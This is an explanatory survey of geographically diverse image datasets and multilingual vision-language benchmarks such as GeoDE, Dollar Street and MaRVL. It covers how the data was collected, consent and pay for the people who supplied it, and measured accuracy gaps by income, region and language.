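More than 4,500 people contributed to GeoDE, each supplying fewer than 14 photographs on average. They had to take new pictures in Appen's phone app with the location function on. Each task asked for up to three photographs of one type of object, and each photograph had to show a different example. The object had to be alone, well lit, in focus, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least a quarter of the frame. The rules barred filters and asked workers to avoid people and vehicle number plates. Appen's staff checked every photograph by hand. Objects in these pictures are probably easier to recognise than those in ordinary snapshots.

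GeoDE's team at first received too few photographs of stoves, so it told workers that a stove meant any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. It then received enough, including 553 from Africa, more than from any other region. Read literally, though, the definition excludes stoves that burn charcoal or wood, which a model trained on Western kitchens is most likely to miss. GeoDE's stoves do vary, and many of the African and South-East Asian ones have one or two burners instead of four, but they vary less than Dollar Street's.

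Each GeoDE photograph cost $1.08, so the whole set cost about $67,000, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a collection the size of the commonly used version of ImageNet would cost about $1.4 million, and one the size of CLIP's training set would cost more than $430 million. Commissioned photographs can plausibly supply a good test set or a modest fine-tuning set, but not the pretraining data for a large model.

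### Two larger collections

Dubey and colleagues built GeoYFCC without commissioning any photographs. They took images from YFCC100M, the large Yahoo Flickr Creative Commons collection, and used their map coordinates to sort them by country. They dropped every country with fewer than 10,000 suitable images and kept a random 20,000 from each country that had more than 20,000. GeoYFCC has 1,147,059 images in 1,261 categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues list it at 330,000 images in their comparison of collections, but elsewhere they put it at more than a million.

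Neither limit helps the regions with the fewest photographs. The lower limit excludes places with few photographs on Flickr, most likely including Sierra Leone. The upper limit stops any single country from dominating, but a country of nine million people can then supply as many pictures as India. Europe has many small, well-photographed countries, and most of GeoYFCC's countries are European.

The labels are noisy because they come from whatever words users typed. The 20 most common tags account for 34% of the images. The mix also differs by country. Dubey and colleagues intended this because they wanted a realistic test of how well models perform in new places. For example, "temple" is the most frequent category in the Cambodian photographs but is rare in the American ones.

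Open Images Extended, an addition to Google's Open Images, used a collection method closer to GeoDE's. Members of the public took the pictures through an app designed like a game. More than 80% of the images come from India, which GeoDE leaves out.

| Collection | Size | Source | Coverage | Labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (MLCommons version) | 38,479 images | Photographers' visits to 404 homes | 63 countries, 44% of images from Asia | 289 topics, tagged by hand, plus household income | CC BY and CC BY-SA |
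| GeoDE | 61,940 images | Paid workers using a phone app | Six regions, 99% of images from 19 countries | 40 classes fixed in advance and checked by hand | CC BY |
| GeoYFCC | 1,147,059 images | Flickr | 62 countries, mostly European | 1,261 categories matched to users' tags | Creative Commons, varies by photograph |
| Open Images Extended | About 478,000 images | Public contributions through a game-like app | More than 80% from India | Automatic labels and written descriptions | None listed by Ramaswamy and colleagues |

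How a team collects photographs affects how they look. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple model to tell which collection a picture came from. It separated GeoDE from GeoYFCC with 96.3% accuracy and from Dollar Street with 96.1%. Some of this accuracy must come from differences in the objects and regions each collection covers. When the team compared pictures of the same object from the same region, GeoDE still looked clearly different from GeoYFCC, but less so from Dollar Street.

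### Consent, pay and privacy

Families in Dollar Street signed a consent form. Photographers told them that people in many countries would see their information and that they could have their pictures removed at any time. Gapminder did not pay the families, so that taking part would be voluntary and photographers could not use money to get into homes. A photographer could offer a small gift, such as a family portrait or a toy for the children. The photographers either volunteered or received the going rate in their country.

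Dollar Street shows people, and anyone who downloads it can see their region, country and income. Gapminder filtered out photographs that could reveal where a family lives, but *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022) acknowledges that somebody could in principle identify individuals. This document, a datasheet that answers standard questions about how a dataset was made, reports that nobody conducted an ethics review or analysed the possible impact on the people shown. The dataset's makers defend this by saying that the families agreed, that Gapminder had screened the pictures, and that the photographs were already public on its website.

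That defence depends on what the families agreed to. They let a photographer into their homes for a website that shows how people live, and years later MLCommons offered the same pictures for training commercial software. The datasheet acknowledges that people may not have had this use in mind, and MLCommons promises to remove any home on request. To make that request, a family in rural Myanmar would have to learn that the dataset exists and find out whom to write to. Removal also doesn't affect copies already downloaded or models already trained.

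Some photographers doubt that a signed form means much in such settings. In PetaPixel's *‘Informed Consent’ and Why it Doesn’t Work* (2016), two humanitarian photographers with decades of experience argue that what their profession calls informed consent is neither informed nor consent and does little to protect the people they photograph. They have a stake in the matter, since they also complain that asking for it makes them miss spontaneous pictures.

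GeoDE avoids most of these difficulties by leaving people out. The workers gave explicit permission for machine-learning use and received payment, and the research team owns the copyright. Only 0.78% of the images contained identifiable information, and this figure probably refers to the photographs as workers submitted them, because Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the released set as free of such information. Some images show unrecognisable passers-by in the distance. Because it leaves people out, GeoDE cannot test a model on weddings, festivals or clothes as people wear them.

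GeoYFCC does contain people, and they had no say in being included. A Flickr user who puts a Creative Commons licence on a photograph gives up some control over the copyright, but as *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) points out, this does not amount to informed consent from the people in the picture. For example, a tourist who photographs a market in Phnom Penh can license the picture but cannot consent for the stallholders.

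Dollar Street's licences are permissive. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues left out any material whose licence forbids commercial use, whereas ImageNet is open only to non-commercial research and teaching. Their paper's summary describes all of Dollar Street as CC BY, which lets anyone reuse a picture if they credit the source. MLCommons' download page, *Dollar Street* (2021), also lists CC BY-SA, which requires people who share an adapted version to release it on the same terms. A company that wants to add the pictures to its own dataset would need to check each picture's licence.

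### The case against collecting this way

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, accept that a representative collection matters for how well a model works. But they object that gathering images and labels from poorer countries still leaves the profits and decisions mostly in rich ones. They compare this to colonial trade, in which colonies supplied labour and raw materials while Europeans kept the lucrative businesses. They wrote before GeoDE and the MLCommons version of Dollar Street appeared, so they criticise general practices, and each criticism applies differently to the two collections.

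Pay is the most concrete of these concerns. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found a median wage of about $2 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They also cite reports that workers at the labelling company Samasource earned around $8 a day while the company made $19 million in a year, though they acknowledge that $8 may be a living wage in some places. GeoDE paid better. Its $1.08 per photograph also covered checking, but a worker who received only 50 cents of that would earn more than the Mechanical Turk median by taking five photographs an hour. Dollar Street's makers did not pay the families because they thought payment would pressure poor households to let a photographer in. That reasoning conflicts directly with the critics' point that others benefit from the pictures.

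Chan and colleagues also object that photographs of poorer countries often show an outsider's view, and that collecting them can mark their subjects as strange ("othering"). Rosling Rönnlund started Dollar Street to counter this. In the media "usually we see only the exotic", she told Time in *This Designer Wants to Prove the World Isn’t as Divided*, meaning the very poor and the very rich. The income figures support her, since most of the images come from homes between those extremes. The photographers were still visitors, though, and Gapminder chose what they photographed. As with tourists' pictures on Flickr, it is uncertain how much this outside view affects the images. GeoDE's workers photographed their own surroundings, but they also followed a list of instructions.

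Chan and colleagues note that online data work requires a device and a stable internet connection, which people in poor countries are less likely to have and often pay more for. People without a smartphone could not contribute to GeoDE, so the poorest homes in its 19 countries are probably missing. Dollar Street's photographers brought their own cameras and could include homes without internet.

Chan and colleagues propose measures that go well beyond better data collection, none of which are part of Dollar Street or GeoDE. They want governments to invest in domestic AI education and infrastructure, much as South Korea used trade protection to build up its electronics and steel industries. They also want companies to open research and management jobs to local people. They quote Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, which refuses to treat Africans "as only data generators or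 consumers".

The critics' economic argument does not count against the collections as tests or training data, because a blind user in Lagos would benefit from an app that recognises Nigerian soap whoever profits from it. Their point about who makes the decisions is relevant to accuracy, though. Researchers at Princeton, Meta and Sony wrote GeoDE's list of classes and defined each one, and workers could only supply pictures that fit. Under the instructions, a charcoal stove did not qualify as a stove, so a worker in Nigeria who cooks on one could not submit a picture of it for that class.

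## How was MaRVL made, and what do scores on it show?

Liu and colleagues let native speakers of five languages decide what MaRVL (Multicultural Reasoning over Vision and Language) should contain, whereas GeoDE's workers could only photograph what was on the researchers' list. A model tested on MaRVL has to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. It can fail because it doesn't recognise a dish or because it doesn't understand Tamil, so a MaRVL score is harder to interpret than a score on Dollar Street or GeoDE.

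### How native speakers chose the concepts and pictures

Many multilingual picture tests started out in English, such as xGQA, which was adapted from an English question set called GQA. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) distinguishes MaRVL from such tests because MaRVL's makers developed it independently in each language.

Liu and colleagues chose Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish, which differ in origin, grammar and, in some cases, script. Tamil and Swahili are also "low-resource" languages, meaning there is comparatively little digital text in them for training models.

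To keep the languages comparable, the team started from one list of topics. From the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a database of vocabulary from languages around the world, they chose 18 fields of meaning that cover concrete things and events, including birds, clothing, fruit, tools, sport, celebrations, musical instruments and religion. In their 2021 conference slides, Liu and colleagues labelled this step "our bias", presumably because they, rather than the native speakers, picked the fields.

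Five native speakers per language then named 5 to 10 concepts for each field, usually by linking to a Wikipedia page. Concepts had to be common or representative among speakers of the language, and preferably physical. The team told the speakers to avoid unusual items of heritage and folklore. It ranked the concepts by votes and kept the top five in each field (more if there was a tie), excluding any that only one person had named. This left 86 to 96 concepts per language, 72.4% of which at least three of the five speakers had named.

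Next, two native speakers per language searched the web for 12 photographs of each concept. The pictures had to look typical of everyday life among speakers of the language. Liu and colleagues also wanted complicated scenes, so they asked for pictures that showed several examples of a concept, the concept in use, or the concept surrounded by varied objects. Basketball was a concept in all five languages, but the players and courts in the pictures differ by language.

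The team dropped any concept with fewer than eight usable pictures. This removed none of the 94 Chinese concepts, but 10 of the 88 Swahili concepts and 11 of the 90 Turkish ones. Because MaRVL's photographs come from the web, this rule could exclude a concept that people rarely post pictures of, even if every speaker had named it.

### Captions that are true of two pairs and false of two

To make the examples, the team randomly selected eight pictures of a concept and arranged them into four pairs. A professional translator who was a native speaker of the language then wrote a caption that was true of two pairs and false of the other two.

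One Tamil caption is about *jallikattu*, a bull-taming contest that is part of an Indian festival. It states that one of the two photos shows more than two players in yellow shirts taming a bull. To judge whether this is true, a model has to understand the Tamil, recognise bull taming and count the players in yellow shirts. The caption is true for the pair that Liu and colleagues show.

Each caption comes with two true pairs and two false ones, so a model that ignores the pictures and relies on the wording will get exactly 50% of the answers right, the same as chance. Liu and colleagues also report consistency, the share of captions for which a model judges all four pairs correctly. Random guessing would achieve this for one caption in 16, or about 6%.

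A second group of native speakers relabelled all the examples without seeing the original answers, and the writers revised the captions where the new label differed from the original. Two more people per language then labelled 200 finished examples. They were right 96.0% of the time on average, from 93.0% for Swahili to 98.0% for Tamil.

The MaRVL paper reports 5,670 examples, built from 1,411 captions and 4,914 photographs. The conference slides list 5,560 examples, so totals in other papers can differ slightly.

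MaRVL has no training set, so developers have to find training examples elsewhere. The standard method is to fine-tune a multilingual model on English examples of the same task and then test it on MaRVL. The MML workshop's *MML 2022 Shared Task* (2022) also prescribed this method for its competition on MaRVL. Setting aside part of MaRVL for training would not help much, since it has only about 1,100 examples per language.

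Some of MaRVL's limits come from who took part. Liu and colleagues recruited workers through two websites, Prolific and ProZ, and paid them £15 to £20 an hour. The ProZ workers lived almost exclusively in Indonesia, India, Turkey, China, Tanzania, Kenya and Somalia, but the Prolific workers lived mostly in North America and Western Europe. Workers from both sites named concepts and picked pictures, so some of those who decided what is common in Tamil or Turkish life may have been living in North America or Western Europe.

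Liu and colleagues found only two to four qualified caption writers per language. If one of two writers likes counting things, up to half of that language's captions may depend on counting. The team does not speak some of the languages, so they relied on other native speakers to catch mistakes.

MaRVL records each example's language but not its location. Researchers can therefore compare Swahili with Turkish, but they cannot separate Kenya from Tanzania or calculate a regional gap in the strict sense.

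### The first scores

Liu and colleagues compared results on MaRVL with results on NLVR2, a 2019 English test of the same task. NLVR2 has 107,292 examples, most of them for training. Its photographs came from Google Images searches for things on ImageNet's class list, so it shares that list's narrow coverage of the world. When Liu and colleagues grouped NLVR2's pictures by visual similarity, many of the groups were dog breeds.

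The team trained seven models on NLVR2 and tested them on MaRVL. Five handled only English. The other two were multilingual versions of UNITER, a model that processes the words of a caption together with 36 regions of a picture. To make one of these, xUNITER, the team took a text model that already covered many languages and pretrained it alternately on English captions with pictures and on plain Wikipedia text in 104 languages. This pretraining data included Tamil text, but none of it was paired with pictures.

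xUNITER scored 72.8% on English NLVR2. The table gives its scores on MaRVL, first with the original captions and then with Google's machine translations of them into English.

| MaRVL language | Original captions | Captions translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Swahili | 55.5% | 64.1% |
| Tamil | 55.1% | 62.4% |
| Turkish | 58.0% | 69.8% |
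| Average | 56.1% | 64.4% |

With the original captions, xUNITER did little better than random guessing. With about 1,100 examples per language, chance alone could move a score by three points either way, so the differences between the languages in that column mean little. Chinese came last even though Chinese text for pretraining is plentiful.

xUNITER's consistency, the share of captions for which it judged all the image pairs correctly, was 7.3% on MaRVL, against 35.6% on NLVR2. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the examples, an accuracy of 56.1% would have produced a consistency of about 10% (0.561⁴). The lower figure suggests that xUNITER often gave the same answer to all four pairs and made little use of the images.

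Translating the captions into English recovered 8.3 of the 16.7 points that xUNITER had lost. The five English-only models scored between 62.1% and 64.5% on the translated captions, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between models tested in the same way. Every model still scored more than eight points lower than on NLVR2.

### Separating the language from the pictures

MaRVL differs from NLVR2 in both its language and its pictures, and the first scores mix the two. To separate them, Liu and colleagues ran a further experiment with Chinese. They translated MaRVL's Chinese captions into English by hand, which removes the language difference and leaves the unfamiliar concepts and pictures. They also translated 250 NLVR2 captions, enough for 1,000 examples, into Chinese. That changes the language and keeps the familiar pictures. The results for xUNITER were:

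| | NLVR2's concepts and pictures | MaRVL's Chinese concepts and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| English captions | 73.0% | 64.4% |
| Chinese captions | 57.1% | 55.0% |

The 64.4% in this table is for Chinese alone with hand translation, and it matches the five-language average above only by coincidence. With machine translation, the Chinese score was 63.3%, so translation errors lowered the score by about one point.

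xUNITER lost 15.9 points when only the language changed, 8.6 when only the concepts and pictures changed, and 18.0 when both changed. The two separate losses sum to 24.5 points, which would have left a score of 48.5%. The combined loss could not be that large because guessing gets about half the answers right.

A simple model of guessing makes this clearer. Suppose xUNITER knows the answer to a share *k* of the examples and flips a coin for the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

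a = k + (1 − k) / 2, which gives k = 2a − 1.

By this formula, xUNITER solved 46.0% of the English NLVR2 examples without guessing. Changing the language reduced that to 14.2%, or 31% of the original share. Changing the concepts and pictures reduced it to 28.8%, or 63% of the original share. If the two changes act independently, making both should leave 31% of 63% of 46.0%, or about 8.9%. That would give an accuracy of 54.4%, and the measured score was 55.0%. Real models do not simply either solve an example or guess, and a score from 1,000 examples is uncertain by about three points. Still, the scores are consistent with each change removing a fixed share of what the model could do.

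The measured drop in accuracy from unfamiliar concepts therefore depends on the language of the captions. It is 8.6 points with English captions but only 2.1 with Chinese captions, because xUNITER's accuracy in Chinese was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. A small gap between two scores near 50% does not show that a model handles both sets of pictures equally well.

Even the 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of culture. NLVR2's test examples came from the same people and procedure as its training examples, which favors a model trained on NLVR2. xUNITER would probably also have scored lower on a new English test made from American photographs by other writers. Liu and colleagues had no such test for comparison, so their experiment cannot separate the loss due to Chinese concepts from the loss that any change of test would cause.

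They also trained xUNITER on NLVR2 examples machine-translated into Chinese, instead of translating the test. It got 61.8% on the Chinese part of MaRVL, close to the 63.3% from translating the test. Either kind of translation recovers much of the accuracy lost to the change of language, but scores on the Chinese pictures remain about ten points below those on English NLVR2.

### Scores since 2021

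By 2024, the best model no longer did worse in MaRVL's languages than in English. Yueqi Song, Simran Khanuja and Graham Neubig tested a range of models on NLVR2 and MaRVL for *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It*. Of the models in this table, only mBLIP was fine-tuned on the task.

| | English (NLVR2) | Indonesian | Chinese | Turkish | Tamil | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
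| Humans | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 81.4% | 80.6% | 83.2% | 87.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 76.4% | 71.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| mBLIP, fine-tuned on NLVR2 | 85.2% | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (Alibaba) | 81.5% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 69.9% | 60.5% | 54.8% |

GPT-4V averaged 82.1% on MaRVL, slightly above its English score, and did better in Turkish and Chinese than in English. The small open model Qwen2-VL-7B matched it in English but fell 26 points behind in Swahili, a gap that an English test would have missed. Song and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4V on examples from either test, so some of its lead may come from having memorized them.

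Fine-tuning the multilingual model mBLIP on English examples widened the gap between its scores in English and on MaRVL. Its English score rose from 67.3% to 85.2%, while its MaRVL score rose from 66.6% to 75.1%.

Translating captions into English now lowers strong models' scores. When Song and colleagues translated MaRVL's captions, GPT-4V fell from 82.1% to 76.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.0% to 70.2%. In one Chinese caption, a word for green with a little cyan in it became "turquoise", and GPT-4V judged the original correctly but the translation wrongly. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) translated questions about videos into other languages and found that newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually did best with questions in the video's own language.

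Part of MaRVL's difficulty is unrelated to language or culture. Developers mostly train vision-language models on single images paired with text, but each MaRVL example has two images. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored only 60.1% on English NLVR2, so its 53.2% on MaRVL is very weak evidence of how much it has learned about Indonesian food. Long captions also add difficulty, and GPT-4V's accuracy fell as captions got longer.

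Newer MaRVL scores for small open models still vary widely. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) reported scores from 50.9% for LLaVA-Next-7B to 80.3% for their own CulturalPangea. They made CulturalPangea by training an earlier multilingual model, Pangea, on millions of questions and answers about people, places, foods and other things from 42 countries. This training raised Pangea's score on MERLIN, a test of naming such things in pictures, by 15.1 points, but raised its MaRVL score by only 1.6 points. A model can apparently learn a lot about particular cultures without doing much better on MaRVL.

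Better language ability can raise the score much more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiM3*, started with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 49.8% on MaRVL, no better than guessing. They combined the weights of its language component with those of a multilingual text-only model, without further training, and the score rose to 62.9%. The part that processes images had not changed, so the 13-point gain cannot have come from better image processing. On Afri-MCQA, a picture test in 16 African languages, a similar merger raised the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B from 38.3% to 45.2%.

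Language remains a large obstacle for open models even when the pictures stay the same. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-30B correctly answered 64.9% of 980 science and mathematics problems with pictures in English, 41.1% in Tamil and 36.1% in Marathi. Mistakes in the translated questions may explain some of the loss, but such mistakes lowered scores by only about a point in MaRVL's tests, and the gap here is more than 20 points.

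Scores on MaRVL's images are not always comparable. *VLURes* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 78 Swahili image-text pairs from MaRVL and compared the results with xUNITER's 55.5%. But it used eight tasks other than MaRVL's own, such as object recognition and captioning, so the improvement it reports reflects both a better model and a different test.

MaRVL is still useful for comparing small open models, whose scores range from chance to about 80%. *VFA* (2026) uses it for this purpose as part of PangeaBench, a collection of 14 datasets in 47 languages. It is probably much less useful for comparing the strongest models. GPT-4V was already within 14 points of human accuracy, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so they would probably all score close to the human level. Differences of a few points between them could then come from ambiguous captions or from MaRVL examples in the models'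 training data.

### Later tests of cultural knowledge

Newer tests include questions about customs and daily life as well as what a picture shows. One of the best known is CVQA, a set of questions about pictures from many countries. *Cultural awareness in AI*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of CVQA's makers work, describes a collaboration of more than 70 researchers and reports that even the best models struggled with the questions.

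CVQA and MaRVL can rank the same models in opposite orders. In tests by Nyandwi and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters scored 69.6% on CVQA and Pangea scored 56.9%. On MaRVL, Llama scored 58.1% and Pangea 78.7%. Neither result shows which model is better with other cultures in general. Pangea's training in many languages probably helps it more with MaRVL's captions than on CVQA, and the two tests also involve different tasks.

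*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 regions using facts about everyday life, such as typical foods, sports and holiday customs. There are three multiple-choice questions about each fact. For a food, the first question names a region and asks which food is typical of it, the second names the food and asks for the region, and the third shows a picture of the food and asks for the region. All the questions are in English and have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models.

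| Form of the question | Best region | Worst region | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: region given, find the thing | United Kingdom, 66.0% | Ethiopia, 43.8% | 22.2 points |
| Text: thing given, find the region | United States, 77.4% | North Korea, 35.5% | 41.9 points |
| Picture given, find the region | China, 82.2% | Algeria, 53.3% | 28.9 points |

The frequently quoted gap between Britain and Ethiopia comes from questions without pictures, so it measures what the models have learned from text. With pictures, the gap falls from 22 points to about 16. The largest gap appears when a model has to name a region from text. American scores rise by 12.5 points compared with the first form of question, and North Korean scores fall by 14. A model that tends to pick a well-known country when it is unsure would produce this pattern, so part of that gap may reflect guessing habits instead of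 knowledge.

Tan and colleagues generated all 4,916 pictures in BLEnD-Vis with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, giving it the question, the answer and the region. In a comparison with real pictures that people had selected, the models' scores differed by only 1.7 points. But because the prompts included the region, the generated pictures may contain scenery or clothing that makes the region easier to guess without recognising the food. This could partly explain why models averaged 69.8% with pictures and 52.0% when the same question named the food in words. GPT-4o scored 92.0% with pictures, but it answered both versions of a question correctly only 60.8% of the time.

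Social rules are even harder. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when behaviour in a picture fits local customs. A model is told the country and must label each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. One pair of pictures shows a plate given as a present in Japan. The plate is offensive with four fish on it, because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", but has no special meaning with three.

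The benchmark has 3,272 such pairs from 16 countries. As with MaRVL's consistency score, a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both pictures right, and random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. The best of 21 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%, about the same as the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 23.0%. Accuracy was lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and higher for Western Europe and South America, especially Argentina and Brazil.

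Yerukola and colleagues then replaced each picture with a written description, such as chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%. So the models miss important details in the pictures, but they still get most pairs wrong when given those details in words. More photographs of chopsticks would do little to fix the remaining errors unless the captions also explained the custom.

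Only 7.2% of the NormViz pairs come from existing web photographs. The rest are AI-generated or AI-edited, because pictures of people breaking a particular custom are rare online. The real photographs were the hardest for the three models that Yerukola and colleagues examined in detail, so the overall scores may overstate the models' ability. Unlike MaRVL, NormViz also has a separate training set of about 64,000 generated pictures with written explanations. Fine-tuning on it raised the small model Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 14.9% to 27.7% but lowered its score for Argentina by 11.5 points.

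## How large are the gaps, and have newer models closed them?

In tests since 2017, recognition systems have consistently done worse on photographs from poorer homes and regions. The measured gap ranges from about 2 points to nearly 40, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers ran the tests. Newer models are more accurate on photographs from both rich and poor homes, but the gap between them has shrunk little, if at all.

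### The first audits

In 2017, after counting the countries in ImageNet and Open Images, Shankar and colleagues tested a classifier trained on each collection. Their workers in Hyderabad had found web photographs of bridegrooms that seemed to show Indian wedding traditions. The ImageNet classifier often labelled these photographs "chain mail", a kind of armour, but labelled some as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment.

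Shankar and colleagues also gathered web photographs from 15 countries and measured the probability that the Open Images classifier gave to the correct label. This probability was nearly always high for American bridegrooms but varied widely for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones. Some other kinds of picture showed little difference between countries. The researchers graphed these probabilities but did not report accuracy, so their results do not give a gap in percentage points.

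The real gaps were probably larger than those measured. The workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, and the team used a classifier to pick relevant pictures from the 15 countries. A bridegroom whom no classifier recognised was therefore less likely to appear in the test.

In 2019, DeVries and colleagues ran six systems on 20,455 Dollar Street photographs and had people judge the labels. On average, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and the gap was larger for some systems. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this, but the results clearly show the direction given here.) Accuracy was about 15 points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso, though the introduction gives 15 to 20 points. Facebook's in-house system showed a similar pattern across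 countries.

Everyone who judged the labels lived in the United States, so they may have misjudged some unfamiliar objects. DeVries and colleagues checked for this and thought the effect was very small.

### Later measurements

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven types of model trained on ImageNet. The table gives their average score against the matching ImageNet classes.

| Monthly income of the home | Top-5 accuracy |
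|---|---|
| $27 to $200 | 18.0% |
| $200 to $684 | 34.1% |
| $685 to $1,997 | 44.7% |
| $1,998 to $19,671 | 57.4% |

The gap between the poorest and richest quarters is 39.4 points. Each of the seven types did better at every step up in income.

Richards and colleagues compared regions instead, counting only each model's first guess. They tested 98 models on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, and accuracy was highest for Europe and lowest for Africa. The average gap between the two for ResNets, a family of image classifiers from 2015, was 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. For the best CLIP model, the gaps were 17.0 and 6.5. In another test on GeoDE, CLIP's accuracy was 85.8% for Europe and 78.7% for Africa, a gap of 7.1 points.

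The more recent figures come from developers' reports on their own models. *SigLIP 2* reports zero-shot accuracy on about 21,000 Dollar Street photographs, with a gap of 28.1 to 33.3 points between the income levels with the best and worst results, depending on model size and image resolution. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a Meta model trained on images without captions or labels scored 69.6% on low-income homes and 90.9% on high-income ones, a gap of 21.3 points. The model scored 76.7% in Africa and 90.7% in Europe, a gap of 14.0 points.

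The DINOv3 test follows a procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero Soriano and colleagues, 2022). Researchers adapt a model to predict Dollar Street's labels, then measure how often it is right.

### Why these figures do not share a scale

| Test | Photographs | What counted as correct | Groups compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
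| DeVries and colleagues | Dollar Street, 2019 version | A person accepted one of five labels | Under $50 and over $3,500 a month | About 10 |
| Gaviria Rojas and colleagues | Dollar Street, 96 topics | A matching ImageNet class among five guesses | Poorest and richest quarters | 39.4 |
| Richards and colleagues, best CLIP | Dollar Street | First guess | Africa and Europe | 17.0 |
| Richards and colleagues, best CLIP | GeoDE | First guess | Africa and Europe | 6.5 |
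| *SigLIP 2* | Dollar Street, 96 topics | Zero-shot label | Best and worst income levels | 28.1 to 33.3 |
| *DINOv3* | Dollar Street, 94 topics | Prediction after adapting the model | Low and high income | 21.3 |
| *DINOv3* | Dollar Street, 94 topics | Prediction after adapting the model | Africa and Europe | 14.0 |

DeVries and colleagues compared more extreme incomes than Gaviria Rojas and colleagues but found a gap only a quarter as large. The two studies used different models and scoring methods. A person can accept "seasoning" as correct for a photograph of spices, but a program that checks for particular ImageNet classes cannot.

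The size of the gap depends as much on the image collection as on the model. The same CLIP model has a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE, whose photographs are clearer and probably leave out the poorest homes. Richards and colleagues also report that a standard ImageNet-trained model correctly classified 23.5% of Dollar Street's photographs and 65.4% of GeoDE's.

The 18.0% that models scored on the poorest homes in 2022 and DINOv3's 69.6% in 2025 therefore don't show that accuracy there nearly quadrupled. The two evaluations used different models, but also different rules for a correct answer and different cutoffs for which homes count as poor.

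Some published figures are also hard to interpret because two papers give different gaps for the same model. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on DINOv3's predecessor, reports that accuracy was 25.7% lower in Africa than in Europe and differed by 31.7% between high and low incomes. The DINOv3 paper lists scores for DINOv2 that differ by 15.7 and 23.1 points. These gaps are 17.5% and 25.5% of the higher scores, so the difference between points and percentages doesn't explain the disagreement.

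### Whether newer models do better

Richards and colleagues compared 98 models on the same tests, from small ImageNet classifiers to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about half a point (0.53) on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 points on three other standard tests of unfamiliar images, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. Accuracy on Dollar Street images from Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on those from Africa.

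The regional gap grew as models improved. Richards and colleagues write that it more than tripled between the weakest models and the best, though the range they give for all models, 7 to 20 points, is slightly less than a tripling. Neither more training data nor larger models narrowed it. On GeoDE, however, they found that accuracy rose at similar rates in every region and that better ImageNet scores did not predict a smaller or larger gap. A mid-sized DINOv2 model had the smallest GeoDE gap, 2.46 points.

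*SigLIP 2* allows a closer comparison because it lists its models beside original SigLIP models of the same size and resolution. It gives the income gap on Dollar Street for eight of these pairs, and the newer model's gap was smaller in all eight, but only by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The report describes the benefits by income and region as very minor or absent. From the smallest SigLIP 2 model to the largest, ImageNet accuracy rises by 11 points and Dollar Street accuracy by 6.7, or about 0.6 points for each ImageNet point. Richards and colleagues found a similar rate two years earlier in a different set of models.

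Three Meta models trained on images alone show a clearer improvement on the test that Goyal and colleagues designed. The earliest, SEERv2 (2022), was trained on a geographically diverse set of images.

| Model | Low income | High income | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 points | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 points |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 points | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 points |
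| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 points | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 points |

Here the gap narrows with each generation, while in Richards and colleagues' test it widens. Both results can occur even if the extra difficulty of photographs from poor homes stays the same, because the gap is largest for models of intermediate accuracy. It is small for very weak models, which fail almost everywhere, and for very strong ones, which succeed almost everywhere.

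Odds make this easier to see. A model's odds are its right answers divided by its wrong ones, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. Suppose the odds are always four times better on photographs from rich homes than on those from poor homes. As the model improves, its scores would be:

| Rich homes | Poor homes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 20.0% | 30.0 points |
| 90% | 69.2% | 20.8 points |
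| 98% | 92.5% | 5.5 points |

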